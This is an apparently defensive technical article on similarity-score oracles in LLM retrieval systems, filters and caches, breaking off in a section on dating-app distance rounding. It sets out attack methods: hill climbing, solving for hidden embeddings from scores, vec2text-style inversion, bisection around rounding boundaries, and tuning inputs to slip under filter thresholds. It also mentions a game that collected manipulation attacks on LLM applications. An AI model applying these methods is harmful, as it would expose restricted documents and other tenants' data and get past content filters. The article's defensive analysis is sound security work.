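# Defending against similarity-score oracles: rounding, hidden scores, noise, query limits and constant-time responses

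## What a similarity-score oracle is and where it occurs in LLM applications

A similarity-score oracle is any part of a system that answers repeated queries by revealing how similar each one is to something hidden. The term "oracle" comes from cryptography, where it means a system that an attacker can query but not look inside. In applications built on large language models (LLMs), the hidden thing may be a stored document, another customer's prompt or the cut-off of a content filter. The answer may be a numerical score, a position in a list or a slightly faster reply than usual. Such answers are called graded feedback because they show how close an attempt came, not only whether it succeeded. A single answer usually reveals little, but a long series can be enough to reconstruct the hidden thing.

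### Embeddings, vector search and thresholds

Software compares texts by meaning with the help of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a model computes from a text or image so that similar inputs get nearby vectors. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, so there is no need to divide by the lengths. The cosine then equals the dot product, which is found by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two embeddings and adding the results.

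For example, an employee might ask a company's document-search assistant how to set up the VPN. The embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers, here (0.8, 0.6, 0), though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The index holds a VPN guide at (0.6, 0.8, 0), a memo on closing the Leeds office at (0, 0.6, 0.8) and a canteen menu at (0, 0, 1). The guide scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, the memo 0.36 and the menu 0. Vector search makes this comparison across the whole index and puts the highest scores first. It finds passages close in meaning to the question even when they share few or no keywords with it.

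Two settings determine which passages a search returns: a match threshold, which is the minimum score a passage needs, and a maximum number of results. Cloudflare's *Retrieval configuration* describes both for its own search product. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes a similar threshold between 0.0 and 1.0 and warns that a high setting may exclude useful passages. At a threshold of 0.5, the employee's question retrieves only the VPN guide. The inputs that pass a cosine threshold form a cone around the stored vector, as *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) explains for face recognition. The angle between an input and the stored vector can be up to 60 degrees at a threshold of 0.5 and up to about 37 degrees at 0.8.

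The assistant gives the retrieved passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Microsoft's *Retrieve grounding data* documents a commercial counterpart, an interface through which a company's own software can fetch extracts from its SharePoint and OneDrive files. The sample responses include relevance scores such as 0.8374363553387588, which Microsoft defines as the cosine similarity between extract and query, normalized to the range from 0 to 1. When the interface became generally available in November 2025, Microsoft (2025) presented the scores as a help with ranking. The interface returns extracts only from content that the calling user may access, and a score beside a text that the user can read in full reveals little more about that text. An oracle arises when a score, or some trace of it, depends on a text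 that the user may not read.

Suppose the staff assistant has a flaw. It searches every document in the company, and when the employee isn't allowed to see a result, it hides the title and text but still shows the score. The Leeds memo is one of these restricted documents.

### Hill climbing

The employee can now find out what the blanked-out document is about. In this example, with invented scores, "office news" gives it 0.41. "Office parties" gives 0.38, so the employee drops that wording. "Office moves" gives 0.52 and "office closures" 0.71. Adding "in York" lowers the score to 0.69, while adding "in Leeds" raises it to 0.83. Six queries have revealed the memo's subject, although the assistant has displayed none of its text. If the assistant had reported only whether the score exceeded 0.8, the first five queries would all have returned "no", and the employee could not have told which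 wording was closer.

This procedure is hill climbing, and it is older than LLMs by decades. Soutar, Gilroy and Stoianov proposed it in 1999 as an attack on biometric matchers, systems that compare a face or fingerprint with a stored template and compute a match score. Adler (2007), in *Biometric System Security*, sets out the steps:

1. Try a number of starting images against the target and keep the one with the highest match score.
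2. Change that image in a random but biometrically reasonable way.
3. Submit the changed image. If its score is higher, it replaces the old one; otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising.

The attack depends largely on the changes being "biometrically reasonable". According to Adler, random changes to single pixels do not converge. For faces, he added small amounts of an eigenface, a typical pattern of variation among faces. Other researchers attacked fingerprint matchers by moving, adding or deleting the small ridge features that the matcher compares. The equivalent for text is to swap in real words and phrases rather than random characters. Text is harder to search in one respect. An image can change by a very small amount, but replacing a word moves the embedding in a jump, so the search may get stuck on a wording that no single replacement improves.

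*Reconstruction of source images from quantized biometric match score data* (Adler, 2004) recounts that vendors claimed nobody could turn a biometric template back into a picture, and that operators therefore treated biometric data as non-identifiable. Hill climbing can reconstruct the picture without access to the template. According to Adler, the attacker needs to be able to submit arbitrary images and see the match scores. Encrypting the stored templates therefore does not stop the attack, and by the same reasoning, neither does encrypting a vector database whose search function still returns scores.

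*ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) treats face matching and RAG as two cases of one problem, since both release cosine scores between a query and stored vectors. The same mathematics applies to both, but the attacker has less control over the input in RAG. In many biometric studies the attacker submits vectors directly, while the user of a staff assistant can only type sentences, which the embedding model converts to vectors.

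### Where the feedback comes out

A visible score is only the most obvious channel. The same assistant can give graded feedback in at least six ways.

| Feedback | What the employee sees | Hidden thing it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance score | 0.83 beside a blanked-out result | The stored vector of that document |
| Moderation or filter score | "violence: 0.12" | The filter's threshold and the rule or model behind it |
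| Logprobs | How probable each piece of the answer was | The text the model has in front of it, including retrieved passages and private instructions |
| Order of results | The blanked-out result above or below the VPN guide | The stored vector, compared with its neighbours |
| Presence or absence | Five results or four; an answer or "nothing found" | Whether a similar item exists, and the retrieval threshold |
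| Response time | A reply that comes faster than usual | What earlier users asked, if the system reuses their results |

Applications often display relevance scores because the search service returns them and a developer finds them useful. In Dominic's forum thread *Fluctuating Relevance Scores in OpenAI Vector Store*, another developer mentions that their application shows the score from each search result next to its citation. This is harmless as long as every reader has access to every cited document.

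Filter scores fit the definition of an oracle a little loosely, since many filters are classifiers that don't compare the input with a stored item. In those filters, the hidden information is the boundary between what passes and what is blocked. A sample result in OpenAI's documentation of its guardrails software contains both a verdict and a score per category, with the whole text flagged, "hate" at 0.95 and "violence" at 0.12. According to a contributor to the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, OpenAI does not publish the thresholds, and they are not simply 0.50. Hiding the filter scores in an application may not conceal much. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide says that the moderation endpoint is free to use, so if the staff assistant relies on that model, an attacker can submit the same text to it directly, read the scores there, and then only has to find the assistant's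 own threshold.

A logprob is the logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a token (a word or piece of a word). Some APIs return logprobs along with the text, and these depend on text that the user does not see. For example, if the Leeds memo is among the passages the assistant passed to the model, "Leeds" becomes a more probable continuation of "The office due to close is", even in an answer that never mentions Leeds.

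A result's rank and its presence in the list both depend on its score, so they can reveal information about the score even when the application shows no numbers. If the blanked-out memo ranks above the VPN guide, its score is higher than the guide's, which anyone with the guide and the embedding model can compute. Removing the blanked-out line can still leave a leak, because an assistant that picks the five best matches from an index shared by all users, and only then drops the forbidden ones, returns four results instead of five when the memo was among them.

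Response time depends on caches. A semantic cache reuses an earlier answer when a new query is similar enough to an old one. A prefix cache speeds up prompts that begin with the same tokens as an earlier prompt. In both cases, a fast reply is evidence about what somebody asked before.

### What the attacker is after

Attackers use these channels for four purposes, which have different requirements. All of them require a way to send queries, normally an account, and nearly all require that the attacker can choose the input freely.

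An attacker's most ambitious goal is to recover a stored vector or the text behind it, and knowing the embedding model helps a great deal. An attacker who can run the model knows the vector of each probe (a query sent to learn about the hidden item rather than for its answer), and can then recover the stored vector by solving equations instead of hill climbing. Access to the model also helps with embedding inversion, the reconstruction of a text from its embedding. Rahimi and colleagues assume an attacker who has access to the feature extractor, the biometric equivalent of the embedding model, and can submit any vector, but hill climbing requires neither. *Reversing the Irreversible* (Gomez-Barrero and Galbally, 2024), a survey of biometric reconstruction, ranks attacks by the knowledge they require and treats the least demanding as the greatest threat, because more people can carry them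 out. Attacks that use only scores are among the less demanding. The survey notes that commercial systems do not always release scores, but that for iris recognition, where most systems follow one algorithm, an attacker can work against open-source software and use the result on a commercial product. Many embedding models are public too, so a defender should not count on the model staying unknown.

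Membership inference requires less. The attacker already has a record, say a leaked draft of the Leeds memo, and wants to know whether it is in the collection. Two identical texts have a cosine similarity of 1, so a single query with the exact wording may be enough if the system stored the passage in one piece. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model. Razeghi and Rahimi cite several demonstrations against RAG systems in which the attacker worked from the retrieved passages or the generated answers. FINOS's *Embedding Extraction and Model Inversion*, an entry in a threat catalogue from the finance industry's open-source foundation, lists both membership inference and reconstruction among the consequences of probing vector similarity APIs, especially where access is unrestricted.

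A third attacker wants to learn about another tenant, meaning another customer whose data share the same index, cache or server. This attacker may use the same methods as before but must also share one of these systems with the target, and an ordinary paid account can be enough for that. The secret may also be short-lived, such as a question a competitor typed an hour ago, which leaves less time for probing.

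The last goal is to adjust an input until its score crosses a threshold. The input may be a harmful request that has to score below a filter's limit, or a planted document that has to score above a retrieval threshold. The attacker does not need to reconstruct anything, and one successful input is enough. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, collected attacks through a game that worked this way. Their 947 players tried to manipulate LLM applications, saw a score from 0 to 100 after each attempt, and moved up a level with a score above 75. They produced 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935, or 5.6 percent, passed. Every player saw the scores, so the data cannot show how much the scores helped. The game still represents the attacker's situation fairly well, since players had an account, could enter free text, received a score after each try, and did not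 know the model's internals.

### Closing a channel and narrowing it

Two standards serve to judge the defences. A defence closes a channel when the output no longer depends on the secret. Write s for the secret, q for any series of queries, and Y for everything that the attacker can observe in return, including the order of results and the timing. The channel is closed if

P(Y | q, s) = P(Y | q, s′) for all q, s and s′.

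Under this condition, sending more queries does not help the attacker. A defence narrows a channel when the output still depends on the secret but the attacker needs more queries to learn it. If the staff assistant searches only the documents that the employee may open, without a shared cache or other trace, its replies are the same whether or not the Leeds memo exists, so the channel is closed. Rounding a displayed score from 0.83 to 0.8 only narrows the channel.

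If each answer from an oracle has m possible values, n answers can distinguish at most mⁿ cases. A score between 0 and 1 with two decimals has 101 possible values, so three scores could in principle single out one candidate in a million (101³ = 1,030,301). With only yes-or-no answers, an attacker would need at least twenty (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), which is less than seven times as many. Real attacks need more queries than these minimums, often far more.

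A defense that limits what an attacker can learn from similarity scores may become less effective as attacks improve. Rahimi and colleagues exploited the distribution of face templates to cut the number of queries needed for score-based reconstruction to about a fifth of what recent attacks had required, with no change to the systems under attack. A query budget taken from a published attack is therefore an estimate of what one method needs, and a better method may need fewer queries.

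A defender cannot always close the oracle. A filter has to respond differently on the two sides of its threshold, so its replies must depend on the threshold. Face login has the same problem, and Rahimi and colleagues conclude that authentication exposes the geometry of the template however well the operator encrypts it. In such cases the defender can only narrow the oracle. But the assistant can do everything the employee is entitled to ask of it without its replies depending on the Leeds memo or another tenant's data.

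## What exact scores let an attacker recover

The employee in the earlier example used each score only to judge whether a new wording was better than the last, but an exact score contains more information than that. An attacker who knows the vector of each probe can treat each score as an equation about the hidden vector and, with enough equations, solve for it. Inversion software can then recover at least some of the text from the vector. The number of queries this takes with exact scores is the baseline for judging rounding and every other defence.

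### One score is one equation

Write f for the hidden vector, with d coordinates, and q for the vector of a probe. If both have length 1, the cosine score c is

c = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + q_d f_d

The attacker can compute q by running the embedding model on the probe, and the application shows c. Only the coordinates of f are unknown, and each is multiplied by a known number, so the equation is linear. Finding all d unknowns takes d independent equations, which means that no probe's vector can be a weighted sum of the others.

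Suppose the staff assistant also holds a restricted note on pay, whose vector is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). The assistant shows the note's score but not its text. The employee calls the unknown coordinates x, y and z and sends three probes.

| Vector of the probe | Score shown | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | x = 0.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.872 | 0.6x + 0.8y = 0.872 |
| (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.768 | 0.6y + 0.8z = 0.768 |

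The first equation gives x directly. Substituting it into the second leaves 0.8y = 0.872 − 0.36 = 0.512, so y = 0.64. The third becomes 0.8z = 0.768 − 0.384 = 0.384, so z = 0.48. The employee now has the exact vector. In hill climbing, each query depends on the previous answer, but the employee could have sent these three probes all at once or from three different accounts.

A probe adds no information if it is a weighted sum of earlier probes. For example, (0.8, 0.6, 0) combines the first two probes, so the employee could have predicted its score, 0.864, without sending it. Knowing that the hidden vector has length 1 saves almost a whole query. After two scores, z² must equal 1 − 0.36 − 0.4096 = 0.2304, so z is either 0.48 or −0.48. In d dimensions, d − 1 independent scores leave at most two candidates.

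Rescaling a score does not protect it if the attacker can convert it back. If an application shows (1 + c)/2 so that scores run from 0 to 1, a displayed 0.936 is a cosine of 0.872. An attacker can also recover the cosine from a distance, since the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2c. When vectors do not have length 1, the squared distance also depends on the unknown length of f. Rahimi and colleagues eliminate that length by sending d + 1 probes and subtracting one equation from all the others.

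Rahimi and colleagues credit the idea of building equations from match scores to Mohanty, Sarkar and Kasturi, who published it in 2007. The method is not specific to faces. *Sub-Linear Privacy-Preserving Near-Neighbor Search* (2016) describes a version for near-neighbour search, the operation that vector databases perform. The attacker takes one more random point than there are dimensions, estimates the distance from each point to the target, and looks for where the spheres around the points intersect. Because the distances are estimates, the result is close to the target but not exact. For face recognition, *Do Not Return Similarity* (2019) states that n distances to known embeddings are enough to recover an n-dimensional embedding.

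### Why fewer queries can be enough

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but they do not fill the space evenly. Suppose the employee knows that every note's embedding in the index is a mixture of two directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Only the two amounts in the mixture are unknown, so the employee needs two queries instead of three. A probe along the first direction scores 0.6 and a probe along the second scores 0.8, so the hidden vector is 0.6 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48).

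An attacker can find such directions with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA takes a sample of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first few of these directions, called principal components, often account for most of the variation in the sample.

Rahimi and colleagues tested the idea on ArcFace and FaceNet, two models that turn a face photo into a vector of 512 numbers. They picked 300 targets from each of two public photo collections. For each target, they computed vectors for 10,000 images of other people, extracted the first 40 principal components and submitted these as probes. Any further probes were chosen at random from the same 10,000 vectors. They counted how many queries it took for the distance between the recovered and true vectors to fall below 1 percent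 of the system's acceptance threshold.

| Probes and method | Queries until the error fell below 1% |
|---|---|
| Principal components, then random real faces | about 50 |
| Random real faces only | about 60 |
| Random vectors, with an image generator to keep the solution face-like | about 90 |
| Random vectors, solved as equations | more than 500 |
| Hill climbing | more than 500 |

The entries of "more than 500" need some care because the tests stopped at 500 queries, twelve short of the 512 equations that determine the vector. The random vectors still left an error of around 0.14, but with exact scores another twelve independent probes would have removed it. The tests also used a simple form of hill climbing that changed the vector in random directions. Adler's method with eigenfaces would probably have needed fewer queries. The paper claims a fivefold saving, which is more cautious than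 the tenfold saving suggested by comparing 50 with 500.

Fifty queries can be enough only if face vectors are highly concentrated. With fewer equations than unknowns, a least-squares solver ordinarily returns a combination of the probes' vectors, so an error below 1 percent means that about fifty vectors could be combined to reproduce a typical test face almost perfectly. Drawing the probes from the right population mattered more than choosing them cleverly. At the same number of queries, PCA probes gave an error 26 to 72 percent lower than random real faces, but both reached the target within about ten queries of each other.

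The third row of the table covers an attacker who cannot choose good probes. Rahimi and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, they adjusted the image so that its vector better matched the observed scores. Many vectors satisfy 90 equations in 512 unknowns, but few of them correspond to a face. An attacker working with text could similarly use a language model to rule out vectors that do not correspond to plausible sentences.

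### From the vector to the text

A recovered vector for the note on pay is still only a list of numbers. The best-known way to turn such a list into words is vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) presented in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It works by repeated correction:

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and vectors writes a first guess from the hidden vector.
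2. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model that produced the hidden vector.
3. A second trained model receives the guess, its vector, the hidden vector and the difference between the two, and writes a corrected text.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps, keeping a correction only if its vector is closer to the hidden one.

In one published example, the hidden text is a sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass. The first attempt, with a similarity of 0.85, gets his name right but his date and place of birth wrong. The fourth attempt is identical to the original.

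Vec2text recovered 92.0 percent of passages word for word in the result that later papers quote most often. That test used 32-token passages, an open embedding model and 50 rounds of correction that tracked several candidate texts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the rate was 60.9 percent at about 32 tokens and 8.0 percent at about 81. An attacker may not need exact recovery, however. When Morris and colleagues tested clinical notes containing invented patient names, they recovered only 26.0 percent of the notes exactly but 89.2 percent of the full names.

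The attack also works on a newer model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for this model and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. It recovered 24.5 percent of general instructions and 47.4 percent of health-related ones, ignoring capitalization. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may account for part of the higher figure. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and one candidate at a time, which is far less searching than in the 92 percent result. They also trained each model only once.

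Training is the most demanding part of vec2text because it needs millions of pairs of texts and vectors. Elaasar and Lopes got these pairs by sending a public collection of about 8.8 million web passages to the embedding service. Training for the OpenAI model then took about 62 hours on five graphics cards. That is a lot of effort for one memo, but the attacker only has to do it once for each embedding model. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) still regards the need for so many pairs as prohibitive, because it assumes that they come from the victim.

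Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, introduced ZSinvert, which requires no training for a particular embedding model. A general language model writes candidate texts, and a search keeps those whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the hidden vector. The program then paraphrases and corrects the best candidates, again guided by cosine similarity. The attacker needs the hidden vector and the ability to query the embedding model. Zhang and colleagues tested ZSinvert on several embedding models and report that it recovers key semantic information about the texts. This is a looser standard than recovering the exact words, but closer to what someone looking for a secret cares about.

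Zero2Text has the same two requirements and tries to make fewer calls to the embedding model. A small language model extends a sentence one token at a time. Zero2Text embeds the possible continuations with its own model, uses a linear map to convert the results to the victim model's space, and sends only the most promising continuations to the victim's embedding service. It then uses the returned vectors to improve the map for the next token. ROUGE-L measures how many words the reconstruction shares with the original in the same order. For two OpenAI models, Kim and colleagues report ROUGE-L scores of about 26 out of 100, compared with about 14 to 15 for the best earlier method in their comparison. Vec2text scored below 10, but they had trained it on 1,000 pairs instead of millions, so the comparison doesn't show how well it performs when fully trained.

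In one example of what such a score means, the original text describes BACnet, a communication protocol for automating buildings. Zero2Text recovered the name, the purpose and several phrases, but added an invented claim about how widely the industry uses it. With a similar reconstruction of a memo, an attacker would learn its subject but could not trust every detail.

In this second step, the attacker queries the embedding model, not the application that holds the secret. Zero2Text sent an average of 2,180 sentences per text to OpenAI's embedding service. If the embedding model is public, the attacker can run it on their own hardware. Either way, the operator of the staff assistant would see only the probes from the first step in its logs.

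An attacker could also skip the first step of solving for the hidden vector. ZSinvert guides its search by cosine similarity, which is what a score oracle returns, so in principle the attacker could submit each candidate sentence to the assistant and use the displayed score. Every candidate would then count against the assistant's query limit, whereas an attacker who has solved for the vector can try as many candidates as the embedding service allows.

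### How far this carries over to documents

The equations hold for any vectors, but the attacker in the face experiments could submit vectors directly and always received a score against a named person. An LLM application usually accepts text, selects which stored items to compare, and may show no scores. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) sorts retrieval systems into three types by what users can see, and none of the types includes a score. Users see the full ranking with the passages, an unordered set of the best matches, or only a generated answer.

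Having to submit text instead of vectors is a small obstacle, because the attacker needs only vectors that are known and independent, and can check a set of sentences for independence before sending any of them. Without further knowledge, about 768 sentences would be enough for the open model GTR-base, 1,024 for Mistral's mistral-embed and 1,536 for text-embedding-3-small. At one query a second, even the longest series takes less than half an hour. An attacker cannot expect to find sentences whose vectors exactly match the principal components, but the vectors of random real faces did nearly as well. The equivalent for documents is a set of ordinary sentences on similar subjects.

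The embedding model is often easy to identify too, since many are public. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, show that an attacker can pick the right model from a list of candidates using only the documents a search returns. A private model gives more protection, because the attacker can't solve the equations without the probes' vectors. Every inversion method that Raelijohn and colleagues reviewed requires either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Hill climbing would still work against a private model. Rahimi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could use a similar model instead of the real one.

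The attacker also has to know exactly what the application embedded and what the score measures. Some assistants let a language model rewrite the question before the search, so the probe's vector differs from the one the attacker computed. Others use a reranker, a second model that reads the query and each retrieved document together and assigns a new relevance score. That score is not a dot product of two vectors, so the linear equation does not apply. Hill climbing can still work if the score rises as the query gets closer to the hidden text.

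A more serious limit is that a search shows scores only for the items it returns. In 1,536 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.026 (1/√1536) with any given target, far below a threshold of 0.5. The probes therefore have to stay close to the hidden document's subject, which the attacker must first guess or find by hill climbing. After that, the restriction is less of a problem. All three probes for the note on pay scored above 0.5, and together they determined the vector completely. On-topic sentences have similar vectors, so their equations differ less from one another and small errors in the scores cause larger errors in the recovered vector, but this hardly matters when the scores show a dozen or more decimals.

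The attacker also needs scores that belong to the same item. If the assistant blanks out several restricted results, the employee may not know whether today's 0.71 refers to the same document as yesterday's 0.83, unless a stable document number appears beside each score. Search systems usually split long documents into passages, each with its own vector. The attacker needs a separate set of scores for each passage, although one probe can return scores for several passages at once.

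Longer passages are also harder to turn back into text. The reconstructions by Morris and colleagues had a word-overlap score of 98.6 on questions from the website Quora, which averaged about 16 tokens, but only 51.5 on news articles cut to 128 tokens. An attacker who solves the equations may therefore get the exact vector of a long passage but only a rough version of its contents.

An attacker can easily meet three of these conditions by writing suitable text, sending enough queries and identifying a public model. The condition least often met is getting an exact score for something the user isn't allowed to read, because most search interfaces show scores only for results the user can open.

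The experiments on text cover only the second half of the attack, from vector to text. In vec2text, ZSinvert and Zero2Text, the attacker starts with the hidden vector, for example from a stolen database. Elaasar and Lopes explicitly exclude attacks that send chosen inputs to a victim's RAG system. The evidence for the first half, from scores to vector, is algebra for documents and measurements for faces. The algebra guarantees that an attacker can recover a vector from as many independent exact scores as it has dimensions. The drop from 512 queries to about 50 depends on how concentrated face vectors are, and Rahimi and colleagues did not test whether document vectors are as concentrated.

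A defender can estimate how much a query limit helps without running an attack. They can embed several thousand passages from the company's own documents, compute the principal components of those embeddings, and count how many components are needed to rebuild the embeddings of passages left out of the sample. If 60 components rebuild them almost perfectly, a limit of 1,000 queries per user offers little protection if the system returns exact scores, even though the embedding has 1,536 dimensions.

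## Rounding the scores

A defender can reduce the information in each answer by rounding the score, which is also called quantization. The application still computes the exact cosine but shows only the nearest value from a fixed list, such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The gap between neighbouring values is the rounding step. Rounding takes about one line of code, doesn't change the index and defeats the simplest attack, but an attacker who knows about it can usually work around it with more queries.

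### The effect on hill climbing

Hill climbing compares the score before and after a small change. If a change raises the true score from 0.812 to 0.815 but the application shows 0.8 both times, the attacker can't tell that it helped. Rounding hides the effect of most small changes, so the attacker usually doesn't know which ones to keep.

In 2001, BioAPI, a specification for software that uses biometric matchers, recommended that matchers release only quantized scores. According to Gomez-Barrero and Galbally, it recommended making the steps as large as possible without compromising recognition accuracy. A biometric specification from The Open Group, an industry standards body, explains that a rogue application can use returned scores to attempt hill climbing, and claims that releasing scores only in discrete increments "eliminates this method of attack". It gives no step size because the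 right one depends on the type of biometric and the algorithm.

Text is harder to defend. The employee's six queries about the Leeds memo scored 0.41, 0.38, 0.52, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.83. Rounded to one decimal, these become 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The employee no longer sees that "office news" scores higher than "office parties", or that adding "in York" slightly lowers the score, but can still see the scores rise as the queries move from office news to closures in Leeds. In this invented example, the useful jumps between wordings are larger than the rounding step.

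### What is left in 768 dimensions

Rounding also puts errors into the linear equations that an attacker can build from scores. The effect of these errors depends on how large the scores are compared with the rounding step. For the note on pay, rounding to one decimal changes the three scores from 0.6, 0.872 and 0.768 to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Solving the equations with the rounded scores gives roughly (0.6, 0.675, 0.494), which has a cosine of 0.9997 with the true vector. Rounding gives almost no protection here because all three scores are much larger than the step of 0.1.

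Scores in a real embedding space can be far smaller. Suppose that

- the hidden vector f has length 1 and 768 coordinates, and every direction is equally likely;
- the attacker can submit vectors, and sends one probe along each coordinate axis;
- the application rounds to the nearest step and returns every score, however low or negative.

Each score is then one coordinate of f. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of 1/√768, or about 0.036. The coordinates closely follow a normal distribution with that standard deviation.

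With two decimals, each rounding error lies somewhere between −0.005 and 0.005, and its average square is 0.01²/12, or about 0.0000083. Over 768 coordinates this adds up to 0.0064. The errors are almost unrelated to f, so the attacker's estimate has a dot product of about 1 with f and a squared length of about 1.0064:

cos ≈ 1 / √1.0064 ≈ 0.997

The estimate is less than five degrees from the truth.

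With one decimal, the step is larger than most of the coordinates. Everything between −0.05 and 0.05 shows as 0, and in a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.036 only about 16.6 percent of values fall outside that range. That leaves about 127 coordinates, with an average size of 0.0665, which show as 0.1 or −0.1. The dot product of the estimate with f is 127 × 0.1 × 0.0665 ≈ 0.845, and the length of the estimate is 0.1 × √127 ≈ 1.127:

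cos ≈ 0.845 / 1.127 ≈ 0.75

The attacker has lost five of every six coordinates and knows little more than the sign of the rest, but the estimate is still only 41 degrees from the true vector. A random guess would be about 90 degrees away.

These assumptions can overstate or understate what an attacker learns. A search that accepts only text, or shows only scores above 0.5, does not give the attacker these 768 answers. But real embeddings do not point in random directions, so an attacker with a sample of similar documents can use the sample to fill in some of what rounding removed.

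An attacker can also succeed with an imperfect vector. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2025), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, attacked a face matcher whose encryption left small errors in its cosine scores. With 512 queries per target, the recovered vectors had average errors of 0.061 and 0.069 for two face models. The matcher accepted errors of up to 0.325 even at the strictest setting tested, and images generated from the recovered vectors passed it at least 98 percent of the time. Hill climbing against the same matcher still had an average error of about 0.35 after 4,000 queries. The score errors came from encryption, but rounding affects the equations in a similar way.

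### Combining many probes

Sending the same probe twice doesn't help the attacker, because the rounding error is the same each time, whereas random noise would differ. Different probes have different errors. Suppose the attacker in the 768-dimensional example repeats the attack with a new, randomly chosen set of 768 perpendicular directions. A coordinate of 0.04 that was rounded to zero in the first round now contributes a little to many scores and pushes some of them across a rounding boundary. The errors in each round's estimate of f point in unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when the attacker averages the estimates.

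If one round gives a cosine of c, then K rounds give about

cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + (1/c² − 1)/K)

The table applies this to four rounding steps.

| Rounding step | 768 probes | 7,680 probes | 76,800 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.9997 | 0.99997 |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

At one query a second, 7,680 probes take a little over two hours and 76,800 take 21 hours. One-decimal rounding therefore delays this attacker by only a few hours unless something else limits the queries. Much larger steps stop the method. With a step of 0.4, a score must exceed 0.2, more than five times the typical size, to round to anything but 0.

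Rounding may hinder an attacker more if they can only type sentences. If their sentences about office closures all score between 0.66 and 0.74 against the Leeds memo, a one-decimal display shows 0.7 for each, and averaging the answers adds no detail. The attacker then needs inputs whose scores lie near a rounding boundary.

### Searching for the boundaries

A displayed 0.8 may stand for any score from 0.75 to 0.85. But if a tiny change to the input turns the display from 0.8 to 0.9, the true score there is almost exactly 0.85. An attacker who can submit vectors can find such a point by bisection. The attacker starts with one vector that shows 0.8 and another that shows 0.9, submits the vector halfway between them, and repeats with the half that contains the change. Each query roughly halves the gap between the true scores at the two ends, so seven queries reduce a gap of 0.1 to less than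 0.001.

The result is a nearly exact equation, q · f = 0.85. At seven queries per equation, the 768 equations take 5,376 queries. The probes lie fairly close together, which magnifies the remaining errors, but the attacker can halve those errors again with one more query per equation. Rahimi and colleagues use the same search on systems that return only yes or no and so have a single boundary. They allow 20 halvings per equation, which shrinks the starting interval about a millionfold.

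A larger rounding step does little against this. There are fewer boundaries to find, but each one is as sharp as before.

Bisection needs an attacker who can submit vectors or make very fine changes to an input. Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, found a way to use the boundaries in ordinary hill climbing with face images:

1. Choose one quarter of the image to improve. Add random noise to the diagonally opposite quarter, just enough to make the displayed score drop by one step.
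2. Try different strengths of an eigenface in the chosen quarter. The true score is now just below a boundary, so a small improvement can lift the displayed score again.
3. Keep the best change, remove the noise and repeat with another eigenface and a randomly chosen quarter.

In the slides for this work, Adler (2004) explains that the method succeeds because matchers add up the evidence from different parts of a face, so spoiling one quarter hardly affects whether a change in another quarter helps.

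Adler tested the attack on commercial face recognition software with five target images and three rounding steps. The match scores were on the vendor's own scale, so he converted them into the probability that two pictures showed the same person. For a representative image, 3,000 rounds raised this probability from 0.229 to 0.998 with a step so fine that it amounted to no rounding, to 0.997 with a medium step and to 0.978 with a large one. Each run needed 135,000 comparisons and took about two hours on a PC of the time. But a system set to accept 1 percent of impostors would have rejected the image produced with the large step. Adler expected improvements to the attack, which used only 100 eigenfaces and stopped after a fixed number of rounds.

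Gomez-Barrero and Galbally consider quantization effective against many hill-climbing methods. They cite two attacks that it does not reliably prevent: Adler's and one based on the downhill simplex algorithm, which moves a group of trial points instead of a single one.

The employee could adapt Adler's trick to the staff assistant by adding irrelevant words to a query until its displayed score falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Any replacement word that raises the score back to 0.8 is probably an improvement. Adding filler words controls the score less precisely than adding image noise, so the employee would not get as close to the rounding boundary.

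### Rounded distances in dating apps

Dating apps that show users how far away other people are have the same problem, because an attacker can give the app a false position. Exact distances from three known positions determine where someone is, since circles drawn around those positions at those distances meet at one point. This is called trilateration, and some apps responded by rounding the distances.

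*Swipe Left for Identity Theft* (Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues, KU Leuven, 2024) examined 15 dating apps with at least 10 million downloads each, in the versions current in January 2023. In six of them, the researchers could find a user's exact or nearly exact location. One of the six, happn, displayed a rounded distance, but its servers also sent the app a finer value that users did not see. This value was rounded up to the next number in a series beginning 249, 499, 999 and 1,999 metres.

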